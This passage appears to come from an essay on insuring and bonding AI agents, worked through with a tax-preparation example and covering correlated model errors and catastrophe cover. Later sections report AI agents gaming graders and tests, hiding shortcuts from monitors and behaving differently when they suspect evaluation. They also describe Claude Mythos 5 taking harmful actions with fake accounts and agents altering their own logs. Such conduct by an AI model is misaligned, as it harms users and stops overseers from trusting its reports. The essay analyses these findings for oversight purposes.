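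Challenge games also work only if challengers can see the evidence. Anyone can rerun a public calculation, but few taxpayers would publish their medical bills so that strangers could look for a missed deduction. Shi and Joo assume that at least one participant can detect and demonstrate any error at a finite cost, and they limit their system to tasks where this is practical. The approach makes sense for those tasks, but it can't help with work that nobody knows how to check, because a wrong result becomes final if nobody can prove the error.

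### False claims and easy promises

A deposit that pays out automatically attracts people who want to trigger the payout. A user can hide instructions in a document to trick an agent into breaking a promise, then collect the money. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues accept this risk because they think an agent should keep its promises even when someone is trying to trick it. They allow only one payout for each promise in each session, but a user who finds a reliable trick can collect again by opening another session.

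Human judgement wouldn't necessarily prevent fraud. If the tax provider forfeited $15,000 to the customer for a $5,000 error, the customer could withhold a medical bill, wait for the return and then produce the bill as proof of a missed deduction. A good trace would help by showing which documents the agent received.

A provider could also cheat. If it knows how to make its agent break a promise, it could pose as a user and take back the deposit through claims before real customers file theirs. The deposit is public, so everyone could see that it was gone, but there would be nothing left to pay customers with valid claims. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025) describes a similar trick in challenge games, where a cheat challenges itself from a second account to win back its own deposit.

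Giving the challenger only part of the forfeited money makes this trick expensive. If half goes to the challenger and half to a public fund, a provider that challenges itself still loses half of its bond. The bond would then have to be $30,000 to keep $15,000 at risk.

In simulations by Bindschaedler and colleagues, independent challengers made false claims a smaller problem by successfully disputing every inflated claim. When claims were inflated and there were no challengers, losses were about five times as high. When challengers colluded, the system wrongly rejected 58% of claims.

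A provider can avoid most payouts without breaking any rule by choosing its promises carefully. It could put up $1 million to back a promise that its tax agent will never email a return to a stranger, and advertise that sum without promising anything about deductions.

### Cheating and starting again

The prospect of losing future business when an error surfaces also deters a provider from careless work. *AME* (2026), a proposal for dividing income among the contributors to generative AI, shows that this expected loss reduces the deposit needed, sometimes to almost nothing. If each surfaced error cost the tax provider $10,000 in future profits, the $15,000 bond could fall to $5,000. But a provider that can close and reopen under a new name may lose very little future business.

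*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an operator that handles other people's money and attracts more of it as its reputation improves. In each period, the operator can work honestly for a fee, or take part of the money and start again with a poor reputation or a new identity. A good reputation therefore gives the operator more future income to lose by stealing, but also more money to steal.

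The balance depends on how much the operator values the future. If a dollar in the next period is worth β (beta) dollars today, a permanent fee of *f* on each dollar entrusted is worth *f* / (1 − β). In the standard example, the fee is 6% and the operator can take 70% of the money. If β is 0.95, the fees from honest work are worth 120% of the money entrusted, which is more than the operator could take, so a better reputation makes cheating less tempting. If β is 0.9, the fees are worth only 60%, and a better reputation makes cheating more tempting. These results apply when reputations change slowly and there is no deposit.

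A deposit can remove the immediate gain from stealing. In the same example, if locking up money costs 5% a period, the deposit would have to be about 62% of the money entrusted. Gatta and colleagues also find that larger deposits never increase the effort an honest operator puts into its work, and can reduce it. Locking up money makes each additional customer less profitable, so the operator has less reason to build its reputation with good work. Gatta and colleagues recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating, preferably one that earns interest.

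Whether cheating is profitable also depends on what happens to the operator's record afterward. In simulations, cheating was generally profitable in fewer situations when the operator had to start again under a new identity than when it could keep its old one with a worse score, because the old identity preserved part of its track record. Starting again is a punishment only if customers are wary of newcomers, and that wariness also makes it harder for honest companies to enter the market.

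The model is about theft, which customers notice. Most customers of a tax provider that skips the $15 fix never learn about their errors, so the provider may keep an excellent reputation for years. It may close before enough errors surface to damage that reputation. A surety can make closing less attractive by requiring a small company's owners to promise repayment personally. They then remain liable for old claims even if they open a new company, but only for errors found while the bond is in force.

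## When many agents make the same error at once

An insurer collects premiums from many customers and uses the money to pay the few who suffer a loss in a given year. This pooling works well when losses are mostly independent, meaning that one customer's loss doesn't make another's more likely. House fires are usually independent, but floods in a single valley are not. Errors by AI agents can be more like floods, because thousands of agents may run on one model and receive the same update on the same day. Trout and colleagues are optimistic about insuring agents, but they list the small number of model developers among the main threats to that market.

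### Why more customers don't help

Suppose for simplicity that every error in the tax example is discovered. If each of the 10,000 returns has an independent 1% chance of a $5,000 error, the yearly loss averages $500,000. The standard deviation, which measures how much the loss varies from year to year, is about $50,000. An insurer that charged $65 a return would collect $650,000, and losses would exceed that in roughly one year in 600.

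Suppose that the agent normally makes no errors, but that each year there is a 1% chance of a faulty update that spoils all 10,000 returns. The average loss is still $500,000, but the standard deviation is about $5 million. The insurer usually pays nothing, but after a faulty update it owes $50 million, which is 77 years of premiums. To be sure of paying, it would have to hold another $49 million in reserve. If holding that reserve costs 8% a year, it adds about $395 to the price of insuring each return, which costs $100 to prepare.

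Xu and colleagues give a general formula for such a common shock. Let *z* be the chance of a shock in a given year, *M*₀ the average claim per customer in an ordinary year, and *M*₁ the average claim in a shock year. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim (the square of its standard deviation) approaches:

*z* × (1 − *z*) × (*M*₁ − *M*₀)²

The formula doesn't include the number of customers, so covering more returns doesn't change the variance. In the example, *z* is 1%, *M*₀ is zero and *M*₁ is $5,000, so the variance is 247,500 and the standard deviation is about $497 a return.

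| Returns insured | Standard deviation per return, independent errors | Standard deviation per return, one shared update |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50 | $497 |
| 10,000 | $5 | $497 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 cents | $497 |

Even a much milder shock adds more to the variability of losses than all the independent errors together. Suppose the agent errs on 1% of returns in an ordinary year and on 20% after a faulty update, which again has a 1% chance each year. The average loss rises only from $50 to $59.50 a return, but the standard deviation of the yearly total rises from $50,000 to about $950,000.

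An insurer can charge extra to prepare for bad years, but this makes insurance expensive. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, premiums with a moderate extra charge for the worst cases covered a year's claims and expenses only 24% of the time. A much larger charge raised this to 80%, but fewer customers bought the insurance.

### Different models, the same wrong answer

An insurer could spread its risk by covering agents that run on different models, provided the models make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%,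 compared with 13% at random.

Models from the same company shared more errors than models from different companies. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. Buyers prefer accurate models, so the models they are most likely to choose may also be the most likely to make the same errors.

Newer models show the same pattern in legal work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions from ten areas of law, including tax. Models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among all 15 got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. The models had to answer from memory, so agents that can look up the law may do better.

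An insurer also needs to know how often every model fails at once, and comparing models two at a time doesn't show this. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model, fitted to the correlation between every pair, predicted only 2.3%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. Even 3% is above the prediction, so an insurer that relied on pairwise correlations would probably hold too little money for the worst years.

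### When one model checks another

Shared errors also make it less useful to have one AI check another. Catalini and colleagues warn that the practice creates false confidence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows how much checking power is lost. If two models err at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ (rho), they err together at the rate:

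*p*₁ × *p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose an agent prepares 10,000 tax returns, a second model prepares them again, and an accountant looks only at returns where the two results differ. Each errs on 1% of returns. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about one return, so the comparison would expose about 99 of the agent's 100 errors. With a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong on about 56 returns. If they made the same mistake on each of those, the comparison would expose only about 44 of the agent's errors.

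The figure of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, in which Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked a GPT, a Claude and a Grok model to judge which of two answers was better. Each judge was right more than 90% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation for tax returns could be quite different.

The second model may still be a good investment. If it costs $2 a return, the provider spends $20,000 on it and about $7,000 on accountants to prevent $220,000 of losses. But both models make the 56 errors that remain, so other companies' agents may well be making them too. And if both models receive the same faulty update, comparing them won't reveal the errors it causes.

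Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge whether statements were true. In the worst case, 37% of the statements both models accepted were false. Choosing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors but hardly changed how often both accepted a false statement. That rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% under one way of reading the models' judgements and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% under another. The models' individual error rates usually mattered more than the correlation, so a more accurate checker may be a better choice than one from a different family.

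They also propose a test that needs no answer key. Each model separately judges a claim and its opposite, such as that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. For a tax return, the claims could be that the customer may deduct a bill and that the customer may not. The test misses the more worrying case, in which both models consistently give the same wrong answer.

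Adding checkers soon stops helping, for much the same mathematical reason that adding customers doesn't help the insurer. If *n* checkers have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ) independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

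A panel can still do better than any of its members. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labelled product data, 21 combinations of models and instructions were worth only 2.6 independent votes, but the panel did better than any single judge. In Kohli's tests, however, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

Correlated errors can also mislead an insurer before it sells a policy. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges gave inflated scores to models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same answer. An insurer that uses an AI to grade an agent's test results could therefore underestimate the agent's error rate and charge too little.

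### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also make the same error because they copy each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with the plans registered in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty automatic test, which correct code couldn't pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault.

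When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An insurer that tested this agent alone would badly underestimate how often it cheats in a team.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. He planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Whether the agents are separate risks therefore depends partly on what they can see of each other's work.

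Catching cheating did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, keeping cheating in the networks at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%.

These results may not apply to every agent. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, no agent cheated on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. An honest mistake, such as a misread tax rule, might not spread in the same way, though it could if agents reuse one another's finished returns as examples.

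### The bond insurers and the housing market

American bond insurers, which pay investors if a borrower defaults, learned in 2008 how dangerous it is to treat shared risks as independent. At first they mainly covered the bonds of cities and other public bodies, which seldom default together. They later guaranteed collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities that repackage many other debts, often including risky home loans. The loans came from different parts of the country and seemed well diversified until house prices fell nearly everywhere.

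In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver recounts that the rating agency Standard & Poor's gave its safest class of CDOs a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years, but about 28% of them defaulted. Chen compares the underestimate of how often all AI models fail together to a known weakness of the models banks used to price CDOs, which understated how many loans would fail at once.

At the start of 2008, bond insurers guaranteed about $2.4 trillion of debt. Most lost their top credit ratings, and the parent company of Ambac, one of the largest, filed for bankruptcy in 2010. The regulator moved Ambac's most troubled policies into a separate account, which at first paid 25 cents in cash for each dollar of valid claims, and investors who had bought a guarantee had to wait for the rest.

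### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The insurance analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. The firm expected cyber insurance to cover 10% to 20% of that.

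The companies themselves bore most of the rest. Large companies' insurance often has high deductibles and limits that are low compared with the cost of a long outage. Many cyber policies also pay for lost income only after a waiting period of several hours. Delta Air Lines put its cost at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike said its contract with Delta capped its liability at less than $10 million.

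Cyber insurers came through the outage comfortably, but mainly because they had covered so little of the loss. The loss was also easy to recognise because the computers wouldn't start. If the update had instead caused small calculation errors, companies might have kept using it for years without noticing.

### Years of claims at once

Errors with a common cause tend to be discovered together. Suppose the tax agent misreads one rule on many returns. Once one customer proves the mistake, the provider can search its traces for every return with the same problem, and lawyers can advertise for other victims.

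A surfacing rate of 20% has a different effect when errors share a cause. If customers discover independent errors one by one, the insurer pays for about 20 of the 100 errors each year. If one update spoils all 10,000 returns, there may instead be a 20% chance that somebody discovers the problem and everyone claims. The average payment is the same, but a year in which everyone claims still costs $50 million. The low surfacing rate only makes such a year rarer, about once in 500 years instead of once in 100.

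The loss can also grow the longer an error goes undiscovered. Suppose a faulty rule makes the agent miss a deduction on 5% of returns, or 500 a year, and each of those customers pays $5,000 too much tax. If somebody notices in the first year, customers can correct their returns and recover the money. After six years, there are 3,000 faulty returns, and the legal deadline for correcting them has passed for about half, so those customers have permanently lost about $7.5 million.

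Until then, the insurer would have seen a reassuring record with no claims from the faulty rule. At the earlier premium of $130,000 a year, it would have collected $780,000 over the six years, and competition might have pushed the premium down. When the claims arrive, they all fall under one annual limit if the policy is claims-made. Under occurrence policies, they may fall under six years' limits, but some of the insurers that wrote them may no longer exist.

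Insurers have seen this with asbestos, which causes disease decades after people breathe it in. The insurance market Lloyd's of London lost about £8 billion between 1988 and 1992, partly because of asbestos and pollution claims under policies sold many years before. Some of the private investors who backed those policies had unlimited liability and were ruined.

### A $50 million loss, layer by layer

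Insurers usually divide a large loss into layers, with a different party paying for each. The table applies this to the year when a faulty update spoils all 10,000 returns and every customer claims. The provider has $1 million of its own. Each row adds a layer to the one above it.

| Protection in place (invented limits) | Who pays the added layer | Left with customers |
|---|---|---|
| None | The provider, $1 million | $49 million |
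| Insurance with a yearly limit of $2 million | The insurer, $2 million | $47 million |
| Reinsurance for the next $8 million | The reinsurer, $8 million | $39 million |
| A catastrophe bond for the next $30 million | Investors, $30 million | $9 million |
| A state backstop for the rest | Taxpayers, $9 million | Nothing |

Zhu recommends a separate aggregate limit, which caps the total paid for all AI losses, so that the insurer knows the most it will have to pay even when a business has several kinds of cover. The provider owes anything above the limit, and customers lose whatever the provider can't pay. Customers who discover errors late are worse off because earlier claims may have used up the money.

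A limit on each policy doesn't stop losses from adding up across policies. An insurer that covers 500 providers for up to $2 million each can owe $1 billion if they all use the same faulty model. It can cap the total cover it sells to users of any one model, but it has to know which model each provider uses. Some insurers exclude model failures altogether, which leaves the entire loss with the provider and its customers.

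Zhu suggests that insurers use two kinds of reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, while there is little data on agents' losses. Under a quota share, the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of the premiums and pays the same percentage of the claims. Aggregate reinsurance pays once an insurer's total claims for the year pass an agreed amount.

A reinsurer can pool the risk of a faulty software update with unrelated risks, such as hurricanes and earthquakes, that an ordinary insurer can't pool. But it may also back dozens of insurers whose customers all use the same model. If 100 companies like the tax provider received the faulty update, the total loss would be $5 billion. Reinsurers therefore also limit their coverage, and the insurer must pay the claims above that limit. If the insurer becomes insolvent, its policyholders lose much of their protection.

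Reinsurers and insurers can also stop selling cover after a disaster. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, and according to Trout, insurers quickly restricted terrorism cover or left the market. Major construction projects and commercial aviation stalled, since banks often require such insurance before they lend. Companies that depend on insured agents could have the same problem after a major AI failure.

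### Using more than one model

The tax provider could reduce the loss itself by preparing half of its returns with a different developer's model. If each model has an independent 1% chance of a faulty update, the chance of losing all 10,000 returns in one year falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. If faulty updates in the two models have a correlation of 0.56, the chance is about 1 in 180. The actual correlation may well be lower, because developers release updates separately and the 0.56 was for errors on individual questions.

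Diversity adds $250,000 to the average yearly loss if the second model normally errs on 2% of returns instead of 1%. The benefit can also be small when models share blind spots. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models chosen for their diversity gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 questions when a majority decided the answer, while comparison groups that answered equally often gave 15.4.

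In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, adding five small open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones raised it from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. On one test, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly more often than the six leading models alone. But the GPT, Claude and Grok panel scored 93.3% on the same test, so the most diverse panel wasn't the most accurate.

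The provider could also release each update to a few customers first. CrowdStrike promised to stage its releases this way after its outage. If an update crashes computers, the company will see this on the first thousand machines and can stop. But the first thousand customers probably won't notice if an update makes an agent miss a deduction, and the provider will then send it to everyone. Staged releases therefore work best for tax software if an accountant checks a random sample of returns before each new stage.

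Diversity reduces losses in a bad year, but the same people as before bear the loss from any error that remains after these precautions.

### A mutual owned by the developers

Trout proposes that AI developers form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. Each member would pay according to its activity and the risks it takes. The mutual could also set safety standards and pay for research that no single company wants to fund. He suggests that if developers refused to set one up, the government should require them to carry catastrophe insurance and all but force insurers to supply it through a joint company.

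*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) borrows a similar idea from shipping, where shipowners have insured each other through mutual clubs since the nineteenth century. These clubs can ask members for more money after an expensive year, which works when one ship sinks and the others are still earning.

A mutual insurer works less well when every member has the same accident. Suppose ten tax providers form a mutual, and each can contribute $1 million. If a faulty update causes a $50 million loss at one of them, the mutual's $10 million covers a fifth of it. If all ten use the same model, the loss is $500 million and the mutual covers 2%. Customers bear nearly all of the rest, because the members have no money left. A mutual of large developers would have far more money but only a few members.

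Trout accepts that pooling isn't very effective for catastrophes. He argues that insurers with a lot to lose will study the danger and insist on precautions. He points out that early nuclear insurers expected about one serious incident in 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while the latest government report at the time estimated one in 20,000 years. This is good evidence that insurers can judge a rare risk carefully, at least when it involves the kind of accident that people notice.

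### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond lets an insurer borrow money in advance to cover a disaster. Investors deposit the money and receive interest and a share of the premium. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer keeps some or all of the deposit; otherwise the investors get it back when the bond ends, often after about three years. In 2023, the insurer Beazley sold the first such bond covering cyber attacks, for $45 million.

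The money is already in an account when the disaster happens, so investors can't refuse to pay or go bankrupt first. They are also unlikely to be ruined, because most hold the bonds alongside many other investments. But they want a generous return for a risk they don't understand well. A premium of 5% a year on the $30 million bond in the table would cost the tax provider $150 a return, although the investors' average loss would be only $30 a return.

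A bond also needs a trigger that both sides can observe. A total outage of a named service for 24 hours would be easy to confirm, but it might not match the insurer's losses. A wrong deduction on thousands of tax returns might not be discovered until the bond has ended and the investors have taken their money back. The loss would then fall on the insurer up to the policy's limit, and on the provider and its customers above that.

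### The state as insurer of last resort

Governments often end up paying for losses that private insurers can't. In 2008 and 2009, the US government committed up to $182 billion to rescue the insurer AIG, which had guaranteed mortgage securities. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout argues that a government can't credibly promise not to help after a major disaster. The government is therefore already exposed to the risk, and charging the companies that create it would reduce the government's costs.

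The Price-Anderson Act, which the US Congress passed in 1957 for nuclear power, is the usual model. It divides the cost of an accident into layers:

1. The operator's private insurance pays the first $500 million. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sells this cover with a lifetime limit for each site, so the limit doesn't start again every year.
2. If the damage is greater, the operators of all the large reactors share the cost equally, up to $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 95 covered reactors, which makes this layer worth about $15 billion.
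3. A surcharge of up to 5% can add about $7.9 million per reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The three amounts come to a little over $16 billion.
4. Above that, Congress has committed itself to decide whether victims need more help.

Victims bear any loss above $16 billion unless Congress votes to pay. The arrangement also gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety, since an accident anywhere could cost it $158 million for each reactor it runs.

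The second layer is the hardest to copy for AI because it depends on many reactors still earning money after one has failed. If five AI developers each promised $158 million, the layer would total $790 million. But if all five models shared a flaw, each developer could face its own claims at the same time. Larger promises would help only if the developers could still pay them.

Trout also criticises the fees that nuclear operators used to pay for government protection. Each fee was a plant's maximum power multiplied by a fixed amount, so an operator couldn't lower it by running the plant more carefully. For AI he proposes a compulsory programme with fees that reflect the risk. A developer would pay each time it trained a large enough model, and the fee would depend on the computing power used. In the earlier example, where a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage,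 a fee equal to the expected loss would be $10 million. The developer would owe this even if no smaller accident ever happened, whereas it would owe the punitive damages that Weil proposes only after such an accident.

A government agency would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster could do, and experts would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey. The survey would include the developers, because they know the most about their own models. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays people more when their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The agency could ignore a developer's estimate when setting its fee, which would remove the developer's main reason to understate the risk. The fees would help pay for safety research.

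The method rewards experts for honesty, but honest experts can all overlook the same danger, and the fee will then be too low for every developer. Experts could also collude, which Trout would punish with heavy fines.

The companion paper *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends strict but limited liability for developers, covering catastrophes and events that could easily have become catastrophes. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims would claim against the developer and not the company that used its model. Victims would know whom to claim against, but they would depend on the state for losses above the limit. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also takes Price-Anderson as its model, and its proposal is meant to compensate victims of AI more generally.

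A programme for catastrophes would probably not cover the tax provider's $50 million loss, which is ruinous for the company but small for a government. Extending it to such losses would bring back moral hazard, because the provider could skip the $80,000 check of a sample before an update and leave taxpayers with most of the risk. The state could make those checks a condition of its protection, but it would then need inspectors to confirm that providers had done them.

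## Models that learn which errors get noticed

A damages award, a higher premium or a forfeited bond takes money from a company. The model that made the error has no money to lose, and it will keep making the same error until someone at the company retrains it, replaces it or limits what it can do. To choose among these, the company needs a measure of how well the model works. If it counts claims, it will favour a model that causes few of them, which may be because the model makes few errors or because customers rarely notice the ones it makes.

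### Two ways to halve the claims

Suppose the tax provider retrains its agent to reduce claims, and paid claims fall from 20 a year to 10. Luck alone would produce a fall that large only about one year in a hundred, so the retraining probably caused it. Either the agent now makes half as many errors, or customers notice half as large a share of its errors.

| | Before | Errors halve | Surfacing rate halves |
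|---|---|---|---|
| Errors a year | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Surfacing rate (*q*) | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Paid claims | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Premium per return | $13 | $6.50 | $6.50 |
| Loss from all errors | $500,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Loss nobody compensates | $400,000 | $200,000 | $450,000 |

The insurer knows only the number of claims, so it cuts the premium in both cases and the provider saves $65,000 a year. If the surfacing rate halved, the errors still cost $500,000 a year, and customers bear more of that than they did before the retraining.

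This can happen without anyone intending it. In an earlier example, 50 of 100 errors were omitted salaries, which surface 38% of the time, and 50 were missed deductions, which surface 2% of the time. So 19 of the 20 claims are about salaries, and engineers who study the claims will naturally work on salaries. If they cut the omitted salaries from 50 to 24, claims fall by about half but errors fall by only about a quarter. The result is worse if the agent asks more questions about employers and, to keep the questionnaire short, fewer about medical bills. If it then omits 22 salaries and misses 78 deductions, claims still fall by about half, but the agent makes as many errors as before.

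The same thing can happen without any retraining. Suppose the provider tests two versions of its agent. The first errs on 0.8% of returns and lists its assumptions, so customers notice a quarter of its errors and make 20 claims. The second errs on 1% and produces a tidy summary, and customers notice only a tenth of its errors and make 10 claims. A provider that compares claims will keep the second version, leaving customers with an extra $150,000 a year in uncompensated losses. Catalini and colleagues call such output "counterfeit utility" because it does well on what people measure but fails to do what they wanted.

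Twenty claims a year are probably far too few to train a model on, so a real provider would more likely use customers' ratings or an automatic grader that scores every return. But a customer who doesn't know about a missed deduction will give the return a good rating, and a grader can only mark down the errors it detects.

### What happens when training penalises the visible part

Google found an accidental example in one of its own training runs. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in this run a penalty for shortcuts (solutions that earn a good score without doing the task properly) was mistakenly applied to that reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

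Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes two more details from Google's longer safety report. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26% over the run, so anyone counting only the mentions would have thought a growing problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without access to the written reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run with the penalty was small and didn't contribute to any released model, and it concerned what a model writes, not what a taxpayer notices. Still, mentions in that run closely parallel claims in the tax example.

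Most advanced models go through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A second experiment, reported in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), examined whether this teaches a model to do what its developers want or whatever it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two, because both kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

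The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run, made two copies of each, and trained the copies on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. The documents for the other described the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

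| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so late in training the model's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted would score well. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of programming style, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. The model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leaders, but its choices changed little when the conflict didn't involve the grader. Using the same method, the researchers measured an average shift towards the grader's preferences of 33 percentage points in an open model and 86 in a version of it that had learned to cheat on its tasks during training.

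These versions of o3 had no safety training, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others, so the percentages don't apply to any product on sale. But the behaviour has a more general cause. Training keeps reinforcing the strategy of working out what the grader rewards, because it scores well on almost every task. A tax agent with this habit would find every deduction that its grader checks, but nothing in its training would tie its behaviour to the customer's interest where the grader never checks.

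### When the agent recognises the test

Insurers hoped to get around the lack of claims data by testing agents before selling cover. That works only if an agent behaves the same way in the test as at work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

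A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave normally. Anthropic also used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where the suspicion affected behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The article criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction, both of which an insurer needs to know.

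There is one rough measurement for a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) gave the model a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% when the instructions opened with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice warns that the results are very tentative.

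If tests understated the tax agent's error rate by the same factor, nearly five, an insurer that measured 1% would charge $13 a return and pay claims of about $49 a return. But it would discover the loss within a year or two and raise the price.

An insurer's mistake about hidden errors could last much longer. Suppose the agent searches more thoroughly for deductions when a task looks like a test. It finds them all, so its only errors in the test are omitted salaries, on 0.5% of returns. An insurer that knows how often omitted salaries are discovered will expect 19 claims a year. In ordinary work the agent also misses 50 deductions a year, one of which is discovered, so the insurer receives 20 claims. That is close to its forecast, so it has no reason to suspect the other 49 missed deductions.

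Even people with full access to the test records can disagree about what good results mean. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against a real software developer. Newer models behaved better in later tests. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. The insurer in the tax example has the same difficulty working out why claims fell.

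More realistic tests help. UK AISI built a simulated workplace for coding agents, where models considered the possibility of a test much less often than they did in the standard tool it started from. It also based some tests on summaries of tasks its own staff had used a coding agent for. An insurer could build test returns from past customers' files, with their permission, at about $80 for each set of answers. The insurer would have to keep replacing them, and it still couldn't be sure the next model wouldn't recognise them.

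### Records as evidence

When a customer notices an error, the agent's trace may be the only evidence of how it happened. An agent that can write to its own records can make that evidence unreliable. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues note that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found altered records in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed from the Hugging Face case.

An agent's explanation of its own conduct can be poor evidence even in an unaltered trace. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people its actions affected were part of the test. It also often went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said real people would be harmed. Models from other companies gave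 similar results.

In a tax dispute, the trace might contain the agent's note that the customer had no medical bills. If the agent never asked about them, the note could defeat a valid claim. A court should therefore give much more weight to separate software's record of the question and the customer's reply than to the agent's summary.

### How common is this in ordinary work?

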